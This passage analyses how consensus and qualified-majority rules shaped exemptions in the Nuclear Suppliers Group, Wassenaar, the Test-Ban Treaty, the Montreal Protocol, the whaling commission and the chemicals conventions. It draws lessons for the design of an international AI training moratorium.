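India set off a nuclear device in 1974, breaking promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. Supplier governments formed the NSG in response. In 1992 the group barred most nuclear sales to any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that does not open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that means any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. As the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains, India's first test came after that date and it kept part of its nuclear complex closed to inspectors, so the 1992 rule cut it off from nearly all nuclear trade.

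In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this isolation. India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the United States would persuade the other suppliers to waive the rule. On 6 August 2008 the US government sent the group's 45 members a draft waiver that, at India's insistence, set no conditions.

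Experts disagreed about whether the application was sound. Srivastava (2008) argued in *NSG Waiver for India* that India would never give up its weapons, and that the deal would eventually place about 90% of its facilities under inspection. US Congress members Edward Markey and Ellen Tauscher opposed an unconditional waiver because they feared that imported fuel would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond by building more bombs.

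The members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August and failed to agree. Their meetings are confidential, but according to leaks reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, several countries proposed more than 50 amendments on the first day. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the waiver, said almost half of the members had proposed about 50 amendments. It named Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as the main sceptics.

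The United States and India produced a new draft on 31 August. It added a promise that members would tell each other about their nuclear dealings with India, and a clause letting them call a meeting if circumstances required. In *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate*, Kimball (2008) called these changes cosmetic and counted more than fifteen states that still wanted real restrictions. He thought it highly unlikely that the group would decide that week.

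The talks took three days. By Srivastava's account, seven countries were still holding out at the end of the first day, 4 September. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating that India would keep its voluntary halt on nuclear tests, would not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology, and would negotiate an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers of inspection. The talks continued until 2.30 the next morning, by which point the main dispute was whether the waiver should end automatically if India tested a weapon.

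Accounts differ on who held out longest. Srivastava names Austria and Ireland, while the Arms Control Association adds New Zealand. Srivastava also mentions reports that China was encouraging the holdouts and wanted a third round of talks, and that Bush called President Hu Jintao before the final session. The Chinese delegation stayed away from that session, and after three hours the German chair announced that the group had approved the waiver. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the group adopted the waiver "by consensus".

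Under unanimity, China's absence would have blocked the waiver. WILPF's statement nevertheless describes the approval as unanimous.

### What the sceptics gained

The United States almost certainly applied pressure. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, telephoned foreign officials throughout the talks. One diplomat told Reuters afterwards that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent" by the Americans, and that the decision met with complete silence. Squassoni (2008), in *Missed Opportunity*, wrote that the group had succumbed to enormous pressure from the Bush administration. WILPF quotes a claim of "nasty threats" and intimidation, which is harder to verify because its statement doesn't describe any particular threat.

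The text of the waiver, published in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), gives the sceptics much less than they had asked for.

| What sceptical states wanted | What the waiver contains |
|---|---|
| Trade ends if India tests a nuclear weapon | Members meet if any of them thinks circumstances require it, then act under the existing guidelines |
| A ban on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology to India | The existing guidelines, which call for restraint in such exports, still apply |
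| An additional protocol as a condition of trade | Members take note of India's commitment to sign one |
| Regular review of whether India still qualifies | Members report approved transfers to each other at each plenary meeting |

They also won a change of wording. Outlook India's *The New US Proposal* reproduces a US draft that bases the new policy on India's "commitments and actions". The final version adds that India reiterated these on 5 September, and that the policy is "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Everyone present knew that the clause on calling a meeting was about nuclear tests, although it doesn't mention them.

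Members often reach consensus by removing the word they disagree on. In November 2026, a conference on conventional weapons discussed legal rules for AI weapons, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. An exemption with similarly vague wording could be dangerous, because the developer would start training under its own interpretation before the reviewers had agreed on theirs.

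The sceptics might have won even less under a two-thirds rule. The August draft would have passed with up to fifteen of the 45 members opposed. By the end of 4 September, seven states were holding out, so the United States would have had up to 38 votes and no need to bargain further. This assumes that governments would have taken the same positions under a different rule, which is doubtful, since some may have asked for amendments only because they knew that a veto gave them leverage. Still, consensus probably extended the talks by two days, and the sceptics used those days to get India's statement into the text.

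Under the formal models described earlier, the proposal would have failed, because one determined objector is enough to block it. But the holdouts in Vienna gave in by the end of the week. One likely reason is that the political consequences of objecting, which are fixed in the volunteer's dilemma, grew worse as other holdouts gave up. Seven governments can share the blame for blocking an American president's three-year project, but the last two or three would each have faced Washington almost alone.

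Many governments had read the draft waiver closely, found what they considered serious faults and proposed specific remedies, so its approval was not the usual kind of rubber-stamping. Each had the formal power to stop it, but they were unwilling to use that power against the United States. A moratorium that gave forty states a veto could run into the same problem whenever a great power sponsored an application, however carefully the smaller states' experts had read it.

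### Why one state can keep the waiver in force

After the decision, governments used national statements to continue the argument about testing. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The text gives this reading some support, because India's commitments, including its halt on testing, are the basis for the waiver, and a test would remove part of that basis. The phrase about national positions lets New Zealand hold this view but doesn't oblige France or Russia to agree.

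The waiver for India refers members to paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines. As Srivastava describes it, members would meet after a nuclear test and take a "consensus decision" on whether to end cooperation. The Arms Control Association pointed out that a single state could therefore prevent the group from cutting off trade. Before the group adopted the waiver on 6 September 2008, the same consensus rule had allowed any member to keep the ban on trade in place.

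The countries most likely to block an end to the waiver would be those with the most to sell to India. By September 2008, Russia had negotiated to build four more reactors there, and France hoped to build six. Either could lose a great deal if the group ended the waiver, while the benefit of a firm response to a nuclear test would be spread across the world.

Each government can still stop its own exports, because the waiver permits sales without requiring them. US law would end American nuclear trade with India if India tested a nuclear weapon, unless the president intervened. American companies might then have to withdraw while French and Russian ones continued. Howard Berman, chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, gave a similar reason when he warned the administration in August 2008 that an unconditional waiver would put American firms at a severe disadvantage.

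The sceptics' proposal for regular reviews could have solved the problem if the waiver had lapsed without a consensus to renew it. But any state could then have ended it without good reason, and a new reactor needs fuel for decades. This makes it easier to understand why India resisted conditions. Training runs last months rather than decades, so an expiry date would be a much smaller burden on an honest AI developer than on an Indian utility, at least if the permission covered only the training and not the later use of the model.

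The group later tightened one part of the arrangement by consensus. During the 2008 talks, the United States had persuaded other governments not to insist on banning enrichment and reprocessing sales to India, partly because the group was already negotiating general criteria that would probably exclude countries outside the NPT. The members adopted such criteria in 2011. According to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, this ended seven years of debate and impasse, and Indian newspapers and opposition parties attacked the new rules as a reversal of the waiver.

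The tightening may have been possible because suppliers gave up very little. In its statement after the waiver, Ireland said it understood that no member intended to sell India this technology. France and Russia therefore had no planned sales to defend, whereas they would have had some if the group had tried to ban reactors. States may find it easier to narrow an exemption before any member has started to profit from it.

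### India's membership bid and China's sales to Pakistan

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016. The United States again supported India, but this time its lobbying did not work. China was the most prominent opponent, maintaining that countries should join the NPT before becoming members, and some other governments also had reservations about admitting a country outside the treaty. The plenary meeting in Seoul that June ended without admitting India, and later meetings didn't resolve the matter.

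China could withstand American pressure better than Austria or Ireland, but that may not be the whole explanation, because membership would have given India more than the waiver did. As a member, India could have vetoed the withdrawal of its waiver or the admission of Pakistan. India had less trouble joining Wassenaar, which does not include China. Wassenaar's members admitted India in December 2017, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, an overview by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

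China also showed how a powerful state can avoid the waiver procedure. Pakistan, like India, has nuclear weapons, is outside the NPT and doesn't open all its facilities to inspection, so the 1992 rule applies to it too. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already committed to supplying a second reactor at Pakistan's Chashma site. It later supplied a third and a fourth, arguing that an agreement made before it joined covered them. The United States replied that these two reactors needed an exemption. China never asked for one, and went on to build two much larger reactors near Karachi.

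The other members could not declare China in breach, because China could have blocked that decision too. Some CoCom governments had similarly decided for themselves that an item needed no approval. A moratorium would have the same gap if it took a consensus to reject a government's claim that an old permission covered its new model.

India's exemption at least came with inspections, a public text and reporting requirements. China's sales faced no collective review, although the IAEA inspects the reactors. Making exemptions very hard to get may therefore stop weaker states from going ahead while encouraging stronger ones to deny that they need permission.

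### Russia and the Wassenaar control lists

Russia was a founding member of Wassenaar, although the Soviet Union had been CoCom's main target. Russia has long had some reservations about the dual-use list. A footnote to the founding rules records that Russia and Ukraine regard it as a reference to help governments choose which goods to control.

According to Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), Russia "consistently vetoed" additions to the control list after invading Ukraine in February 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, also attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto. The members' discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't count the vetoes or read the reasons for them.

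"Consistently" is probably too strong. NTI records that Wassenaar members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 they updated their controls on hacking and internet surveillance tools but could not agree on quantum computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that they considered militarily insignificant.

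Many of the recent changes loosened controls. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the amendments that the EU took from the latest lists of Wassenaar and similar groups. The power threshold for a common type of industrial laser doubled from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the threshold for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The clearest tightening, on machines that make DNA, came from the Australia Group, which controls chemical and biological goods by consensus and does not include Russia. This fits the view that the obstacle at Wassenaar is Russia's veto rather than a general reluctance to add controls, though biological equipment may also be less controversial than computer chips.

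EU sanctions give Russia an obvious reason to object to new Wassenaar controls. EU law bans the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, and the EU normally copies Wassenaar's decisions into that list. If Russia had accepted a new control on chips, it would have extended the sanctions against itself. Its vetoes therefore don't necessarily reflect a view on whether quantum computers or advanced chips are dangerous.

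The default outcome also favours anyone who wants fewer controls. A technology invented after members last revised the list starts out uncontrolled, and one objection is enough to keep it off the list. MIRI's draft agreement would preserve an outdated FLOP limit in the same way.

### Controls adopted outside the Arrangement

Revisions to Wassenaar's common lists need consensus, so NTI's overview is wrong to say that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no veto over them. However, no member can stop another from controlling additional goods under its own laws, and a growing number of governments have done so since 2022. New Zealand, for example, introduced national controls on materials processing, electronics and computers in October 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter's *Issue #61* (2025).

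The EU found it harder to act alone. Its regulation allows the European Commission to update the common dual-use list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted through international export-control groups or treaties. A Russian veto at Wassenaar could therefore block updates to the EU's list too. Some member states had adopted national controls, but goods move freely within the EU. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* quotes Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, warning that companies could move a product from a state that controlled it to one that didn't, and export it from there.

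In January 2024 the Commission proposed a way around the veto. The member states would confirm that they accepted the blocked controls as commitments, even though Wassenaar had never formally adopted them, and the Commission could then add them to the list. The member states confirmed this on 23 May 2025. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, 22 months after the proposal. The additions included quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips.

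The new entry matters for AI because it covers chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000. This score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores about 15,800.

The EU used the same method the following year. Member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting list took effect on 20 November. It extends the controls to data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000, if their performance per unit of area is high enough, and to more of the equipment for making advanced chips. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway, which is outside the EU, will update its own list to match.

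The Commission's additions take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within two months. Either can extend the deadline by two months. Silence therefore counts as approval, and Russia has no say, whereas it could block a control by objecting under the procedure the EU replaced.

This workaround suits restrictions much better than exemptions. A government can usually adopt stricter domestic rules than a treaty requires without breaking the treaty. But if it wants to permit something the treaty forbids and its exemption is vetoed, it can go ahead only by breaking the treaty or by claiming that the rules don't apply, as China did over Pakistan. A veto over new restrictions may therefore do less damage than it appears to, while a state whose exemption is vetoed must decide whether to stay in the agreement.

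Even a restriction imposed by one government alone works only if that government controls something that others need. European export controls limit other countries' access to chips because much of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment comes from Europe. If the EU only held its own developers to a lower FLOP limit, that would not prevent a dangerous training run in a country that kept the old limit.

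Separate lists also have drawbacks. Exporters have to compare several sets of rules, buyers can look for the most lenient supplier, and each government has less reason to bring its evidence to the common meeting. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing bodies, which suggests that many governments still value them for exchanging information and making technical updates.

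Wassenaar's next plenary meeting, marking its thirtieth anniversary, was due in Vienna in December 2026 under South Korean chairmanship. No report of its outcome had appeared by 4 December, so it was not yet known whether Russia had changed its position.

### Article VIII of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

Negotiators sometimes choose a veto to make exemptions nearly impossible. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes such as digging canals or releasing natural gas. Earlier agreements had allowed peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred of them. In June 1972 the IAEA's governing board approved procedures for observing such explosions, which the agency published as *Guidelines for the International Observation by the Agency of Nuclear Explosions* (1973).

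India called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. A peaceful explosion can teach its designers much of what they would learn from a weapons test, and inspectors can't remove that knowledge afterwards. Reviewers of AI training runs would face a similar difficulty, even if the developer were honest.

During the negotiations, China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful explosions, and most other governments did not. The compromise, Article VIII, provides for a conference to review the treaty ten years after it enters into force. Any member can ask that conference to consider allowing underground peaceful explosions, but the conference can move towards permitting them only if it decides by consensus that they may be permitted.

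That decision would not itself authorise an explosion, because the conference would still have to work out an amendment that ruled out any military benefit, which may be technically impossible. A majority of all member states would have to vote for the amendment, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it would have to ratify it before it took effect. A state that opposed peaceful explosions could therefore stop them at the conference by refusing to join a consensus, or later by voting against the amendment.

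The two stages treat absent states differently. A state that missed the review conference could not prevent a consensus, but the amendment would fail at the later vote if more than half of the members stayed away, even if no state opposed it. Under the NSG's rule, by contrast, China's absence on the last day made the India waiver easier to pass.

Article VIII allowed China to accept a complete ban without formally abandoning its position, while the other governments could be confident that the exception would almost certainly never be used. A similar clause might help states agree on a moratorium if one of them insisted on keeping open the possibility of a very risky category of training run. It would work poorly for the antibiotics model, whose developers need an answer within months.

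The article is evidence of what negotiators were willing to accept, but it has never been tested in practice. The treaty is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. The ten-year period before the review conference has therefore not begun.

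## Qualified majorities in environmental treaties

Unlike CoCom, the NSG and Wassenaar, several environmental treaties allow members to outvote a state that keeps objecting. Members normally seek consensus first, and if that fails, a two-thirds or three-quarters majority can decide. They rarely vote under most of these treaties, so much of the evidence concerns decisions where a vote was possible but not held.

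### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 2 lets members adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must make every effort to reach consensus, and can use a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. The secretariat must circulate each proposal at least six months before the meeting, a safeguard that the book's AI treaty lacks.

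At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users great weight. An amendment published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat replaced this test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries and one among the others.

The protocol now has 198 parties, roughly three quarters of them developing countries. If every party voted, the developing countries could reach the required two thirds by themselves, so the separate majorities mainly protect the industrialised countries, about 25 of which can block an adjustment. Requiring a majority of the developing countries protects them only if many stay away, because at full attendance no proposal can reach 132 votes without more than half of them. In a moratorium with forty members, six of which have large AI industries, requiring a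 separate majority among the six would likewise matter much more than requiring one among the other thirty-four.

An adjustment binds every member without ratification, and a government that can't accept one has to leave the treaty. The majority has this power only over chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes going back to the parties' second meeting. None is known to have gone to a vote, and legal commentators usually describe them as consensus decisions. The possibility of losing a vote may have persuaded some reluctant governments to compromise. But the record would look the same if governments had agreed without that pressure, which became easier once chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

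### Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide

The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide are among the closest precedents for exemptions from an AI moratorium. Farmers use this gas to kill pests in soil before planting. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it on 1 January 2005, except for a few purposes, including uses that members jointly agreed were critical.

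The members decide on critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide as ordinary matters of substance, for which their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote rather than requiring the double majority. A use qualifies as critical if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. The applicant must also show that it is trying to use less methyl bromide and find substitutes.

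Growers apply to their own government, which decides what to nominate. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the agency invited applications every year, and each round took up to three years, including the domestic rule that followed the members' approval. A specialist committee reviews the nominations on behalf of the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). For exemptions covering 2025, TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024) appeared in May and another report followed in August, before the members decided at their annual meeting.

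The panel gives advice that governments are free to ignore. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which covers the 2025 exemptions, calls the panel's reports "science-based, independent and robust" but asks all parties only to "strive to respect" the results.

A three-year procedure would be of little use to the institute with the antibiotics model, and the institute might do better to wait than to apply. If the computation needed for its run kept falling threefold a year, the run would shrink from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in that time, only slightly above the limit in the two draft agreements.

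The annual meeting in Nairobi in November 2003 ended without a decision on the first round of exemptions. By that year the protocol had limited industrialised countries to 30% of their 1991 levels of methyl bromide, but the United States asked for exemptions for 2005 worth about 39% of its 1991 level. That would have allowed American farmers more methyl bromide after the ban than just before it, and European governments objected.

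The members held their first extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004. Their compromise allowed the United States 35%, but capped new production and imports at 30% and required the rest to come from stockpiles. This gave American growers most of what they wanted and kept production within the old limit.

A vote in Nairobi would have been risky for the United States. Because the ban applied by default, the American request needed a two-thirds majority, and slightly more than a third of the votes could block it. But if the other members had defeated the request, they could have lost the cooperation of the largest user of the chemical. Both sides chose to hold a second meeting instead. A request by the United States or China for an AI exemption could easily lead to the same choice, however many votes its opponents had.

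The early approvals were large. In March 2004, the members agreed to more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, according to Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine. Later that year, they added more for 2005, approved over 11,700 tonnes for 2006 and provisionally granted another 3,000. In the magazine's view, developed countries had managed to extend a use they should have ended.

The amounts then fell steeply. The American authorisation for 2005 was more than a third of the 1991 level, and the one for 2013 was about 2%. By 2025 only one country held a critical-use exemption, according to a compliance report from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

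The annual approvals may have contributed to this decline, because an exemption ended unless a government could justify it again. Growers were also learning to use other chemicals and methods, which would have reduced requests under almost any rule. Still, the arrangement worked without an automatic right to renewal, and users could not keep old exemptions in force by blocking a decision to end them.

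### Whale hunts under the moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and it took effect in 1986. Indigenous and other local communities in Alaska, Greenland, eastern Russia and the Caribbean state of St Vincent and the Grenadines may still hunt whales for their own needs. Each hunt depends on a catch limit in the Schedule, the treaty's binding list of rules, and changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes cast.

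The limits used to expire every few years, and the hunters' governments then had to win three quarters of the votes again, which gave other members leverage. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked a new quota for hunters in Alaska and Russia by keeping the vote just short of three quarters. The Commission had refused Japan a quota for its own coastal whalers, and Japan objected to this as a double standard. The Commission approved the Alaskan and Russian quota at a special meeting that October.

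This was the hold-up that Buchanan and Tullock described, but slightly more than a quarter of the voters were enough to cause it without a veto. A qualified majority protects an applicant from one stubborn government, but not from a well-organised bloc with an unrelated demand.

Greenland's request in 2012 was different because it lost by 34 votes to 25, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission* (2018), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, records that the IWC approved the other hunts that year but not Greenland's. Critics argued that Greenland was asking for more whales than its people needed and selling some of the meat commercially. The refusal therefore doesn't count as paralysis, even if it was wrong.

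Greenland then set its own quotas and continued hunting. The Commission approved new limits in 2014. A refusal is hard to enforce against a government that thinks the activity is legitimate and controls the people doing it.

In 2018 the four governments combined their requests in one proposal. They asked for a one-time seven-year extension, until 2025, followed by automatic renewal every six years as long as the scientists advised that the hunt wouldn't harm the whales. Several Latin American governments opposed the automatic renewal. Chile wanted it removed and accused Greenland of hunting commercially under another name.

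The four governments consulted overnight and returned with a revised text, which strengthened the Commission's review and promised better animal welfare. Most speakers supported it and many wanted to adopt it by consensus, but Costa Rica still objected. The chair called a vote, and the proposal passed by 58 to 7.

| Votes at the 2018 meeting | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes for or against | Result |
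|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence hunts and automatic renewal | 58 | 7 | 5 | 89% | Passed |
| South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | Failed |
| Japan's package on commercial catch limits and voting rules | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | Failed |

The sponsors probably had enough votes for their first draft, but they changed it to win over the minority. They may have wanted a comfortable margin or a decision that opponents would accept. The parties still negotiated, but the vote limited what the last objectors could demand. The International Union for Conservation of Nature suggested dropping the renewal clause so that everyone could support the rest. Under a consensus rule, the four governments might have had to accept that.

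The count also depended on which members were present and eligible to vote. The IWC had 89 members, but 14 didn't attend, and the Commission had suspended the voting rights of 16 over unpaid dues. If the rule had required three quarters of all members, the hunts would have needed 67 votes and failed with 58, even though only seven governments opposed them.

Combining the requests probably helped Greenland, whose hunt was the most controversial. Argentina said it had no problem with the Alaskan hunt but couldn't fully support the package. Forty governments voting on five AI exemptions at once would face the same difficulty, since a doubtful project could pass because it was grouped with four good ones.

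### What automatic renewal changes

Before 2018, just over a quarter of the voters could end a subsistence whale hunt by refusing to renew its quota. Since the rules changed that year, withholding votes alone can't stop a hunt of a healthy stock. The quota continues if the Scientific Committee still considers it safe, the hunting country hasn't asked for a different number, and the Commission accepts that the country has reported on time and that the hunt hasn't changed. The first renewal period runs from 2026 to 2031.

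ArcticToday's *Subsistence whalers celebrate, but doubts cloud the future of international whaling cooperation* called this the biggest policy change at the meeting. Denmark, which represents Greenland, thought the change would take politics out of the decision, but campaigners said it weakened the Commission's scrutiny.

Both views may be right. Renewing quotas through a scientific test removes the opportunity for the kind of bargaining that delayed the Alaskan quota in 2002, but it also reduces the pressure on hunting countries to show that their communities still need the whales. Iceland praised the change because indigenous people would no longer have to keep proving their need.

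The clause suits whaling better than it would suit AI. Scientists can count whales, and a subsistence hunt changes little in six years. An AI exemption renewed on the same terms could cover much more capable models in its sixth year than in its first, even with no increase in FLOP. Its renewal would have to depend on a test of what the models can do, as renewal of the hunt depends on a healthy whale stock.

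### Objections, special permits and exits

The whaling treaty lets a state avoid a new rule by formally objecting to it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected after the 1982 vote for a moratorium, so it did not bind them at first. Norway still hunts commercially under its objection. Japan later withdrew its objection but continued whaling under special permits for scientific research, which each government can issue without a vote.

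The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's scientific aims in the Antarctic didn't justify the number of whales it was killing. Japan stopped that programme and soon announced another. States can therefore argue for years about an exemption that one of them is already using. A clause allowing each government to exempt AI "safety research" on its own authority would invite the same argument, and any harm would be harder to undo.

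Japan's 2018 package would have set catch limits for commercial whaling and let a simple majority change the Schedule. India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise. After losing the vote on the package, Japan said it would reconsider its position in the International Whaling Commission. It left the following year and resumed commercial whaling.

Iceland did not object to the whaling moratorium in 1982. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with an objection to the moratorium. Norway kept its objection throughout and never left. Opt-outs seem to help a body keep members that would otherwise leave, although three countries are too few to prove it.

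Opt-outs keep objecting states in a treaty by letting them do what it forbids. The whaling moratorium can survive some exceptions because killing a few hundred whales under an objection need not wipe out a species, but an AI moratorium meant to prevent a single catastrophic training run could not. Refusing to allow opt-outs doesn't solve the problem, however, if the objecting state can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice.

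### Stockholm's vote on pentachlorophenol

The Stockholm Convention bans or restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and the Rotterdam Convention requires exporters of certain hazardous chemicals to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept them. Stockholm has 186 parties and Rotterdam has 167. Many countries belong to both, and the parties to the two treaties have held joint meetings since 2013. But Rotterdam's parties can add a chemical to the treaty's list only by consensus, while Stockholm's parties may use a three-quarters vote if all efforts at consensus fail.

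Members of the Stockholm Convention first held such a vote in 2015, over pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative. The convention's scientific committee had recommended a ban, but India questioned the committee's process and conclusions. The official report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also records an argument that banning the chemical would make wood rot faster and increase demand for timber.

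Near the end of the meeting, India proposed allowing the chemical in the production of fibreboard and particle board for at least ten years. The EU and the African countries refused to consider a new proposal so late. The president suggested postponing the decision until the next meeting. Under a consensus rule, this would probably have delayed the decision by two years.

Switzerland then asked whether the parties had exhausted every effort to agree. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2015 Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam* (2015) reports two shows of hands. The parties first agreed to vote by 91 to 1, with 8 abstentions, and then added pentachlorophenol to the list by 90 to 2, again with 8 abstentions.

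Only 100 votes were recorded, although 161 of the convention's 179 parties had taken part in the meeting. The EU cast 26 of those votes for its member states. If the rule had required three quarters of all parties, the ban would have needed 135 votes and failed. One government that abstained complained that nobody knew how many parties were present.

Several governments regretted the vote, even though the majority was overwhelming. China called consensus a fundamental principle. Antigua and Barbuda replied, in effect, that a country shouldn't block a decision without giving adequate reasons. A few minutes later, the parties to a third treaty, the Basel Convention, who were meeting alongside those of the other two, had to decide on guidelines for electronic waste. They didn't want another vote, so they adopted the guidelines provisionally and noted India's reservations.

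The vote may have had very little effect on India. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's copy of the official notice, any party had a year to declare that it couldn't accept the new listing. India didn't need to do that, because it had declared on joining that new listings would bind it only if it ratified them. In 2020 it accepted seven listings. These included hexachlorobutadiene, which was also listed at the 2015 meeting, but not pentachlorophenol.

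The majority therefore kept India from blocking the ban for everybody else, but didn't force India to stop using the chemical. This makes qualified majorities easier to accept in a chemicals treaty than in an AI moratorium. A country that refuses to ban a wood preservative mainly contaminates its own soil, though some of the chemical travels as far as the Arctic. If an exempted AI model turns out to be dangerous, a country that voted against the exemption can't opt out of the risk.

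### Chrysotile and Rotterdam's backlog

When a chemical is added to Rotterdam's main list, importing countries receive information about its dangers and decide whether to allow it in. Exporters must respect their decisions, but the listing itself does not ban the chemical. The members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, met every requirement for the list. In 2025, six members still opposed adding it, and the others postponed the matter again, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025).

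This is unusually clear evidence of paralysis, because the states that failed to approve the listing had agreed that it met their criteria. Their objections presumably concern the consequences of listing, such as lost sales. Russia and Kazakhstan are major producers of chrysotile.

The 2025 meeting added two pesticides, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, and deferred eight other proposals.

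| Deferred in 2025 | Opponents that the Bulletin reports |
|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos | Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Russia and Iran; India had reservations |
| Mercury | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan and Russia |
| Iprodione | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala and Iran |
| Paraquat | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | The same five and Guyana |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Six members |
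| Acetochlor | Several members |

If six members voted against a chemical under Stockholm's rule, eighteen votes in favour would be enough to add it, provided the meeting had a quorum. But the table may understate the opposition. Once one government has blocked a proposal, others that dislike it can stay silent and avoid the blame. Many members spoke against listing methyl bromide at the start of the meeting, but only two opposed it at the end.

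Some deferred chemicals are eventually listed. The Rotterdam Convention's members agreed in 2015 that fenthion met the criteria and listed it ten years later, when nobody objected. Paraquat has still not been listed. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* quotes Fredrick Otieno, a Kenyan campaigner, who counted six meetings at which governments had blocked its listing, a delay of twelve years.

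In September 2025 the expert committee that recommends chemicals considered 35 national bans or restrictions on 18 pesticides and found that many did not meet the criteria, often because the government hadn't studied the risks under local conditions (Mng'anya, 2025, *Summary of the 21st Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee*). This screening makes it less likely that the member states are merely catching the committee's mistakes. The members of both conventions meet every two years, so they were not due to reconsider the deferred chemicals in 2026.

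### Is it the rule or the stakes?

From 2022 to 2025, the Stockholm Convention's members met three times and added seven chemicals or groups of chemicals to its list. The Rotterdam Convention's members added five over the same three meetings, but failed to add at least five others each time. The raw totals exaggerate the difference, because the same blocked chemicals are counted again at every Rotterdam meeting. The chemicals also differ, since many countries may have stopped using a chemical by the time it reaches Stockholm's list.

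The pesticide chlorpyrifos allows a better comparison because both bodies considered it at the 2025 meetings. On 4 May, Stockholm's members agreed to end its production and use, apart from a list of temporary exemptions. On 8 May, Rotterdam's members failed to agree on a weaker measure, which would have required information and consent before countries traded it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that states block Rotterdam listings because the stakes are higher. The two decisions were four days apart and involved the same chemical and largely the same delegations. Russia could block the Rotterdam listing alone but would have needed many allies to block the earlier decision.

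However, the conventions differed in more than their voting rules. Stockholm allowed exemptions to satisfy doubtful governments, and any that remained dissatisfied could opt out. A Rotterdam listing offers neither option. For instance, the Rotterdam Convention's decision on carbosulfan set a single effective date for all parties. Russia might therefore have accepted the Stockholm ban because of its exemptions rather than because it feared losing a vote.

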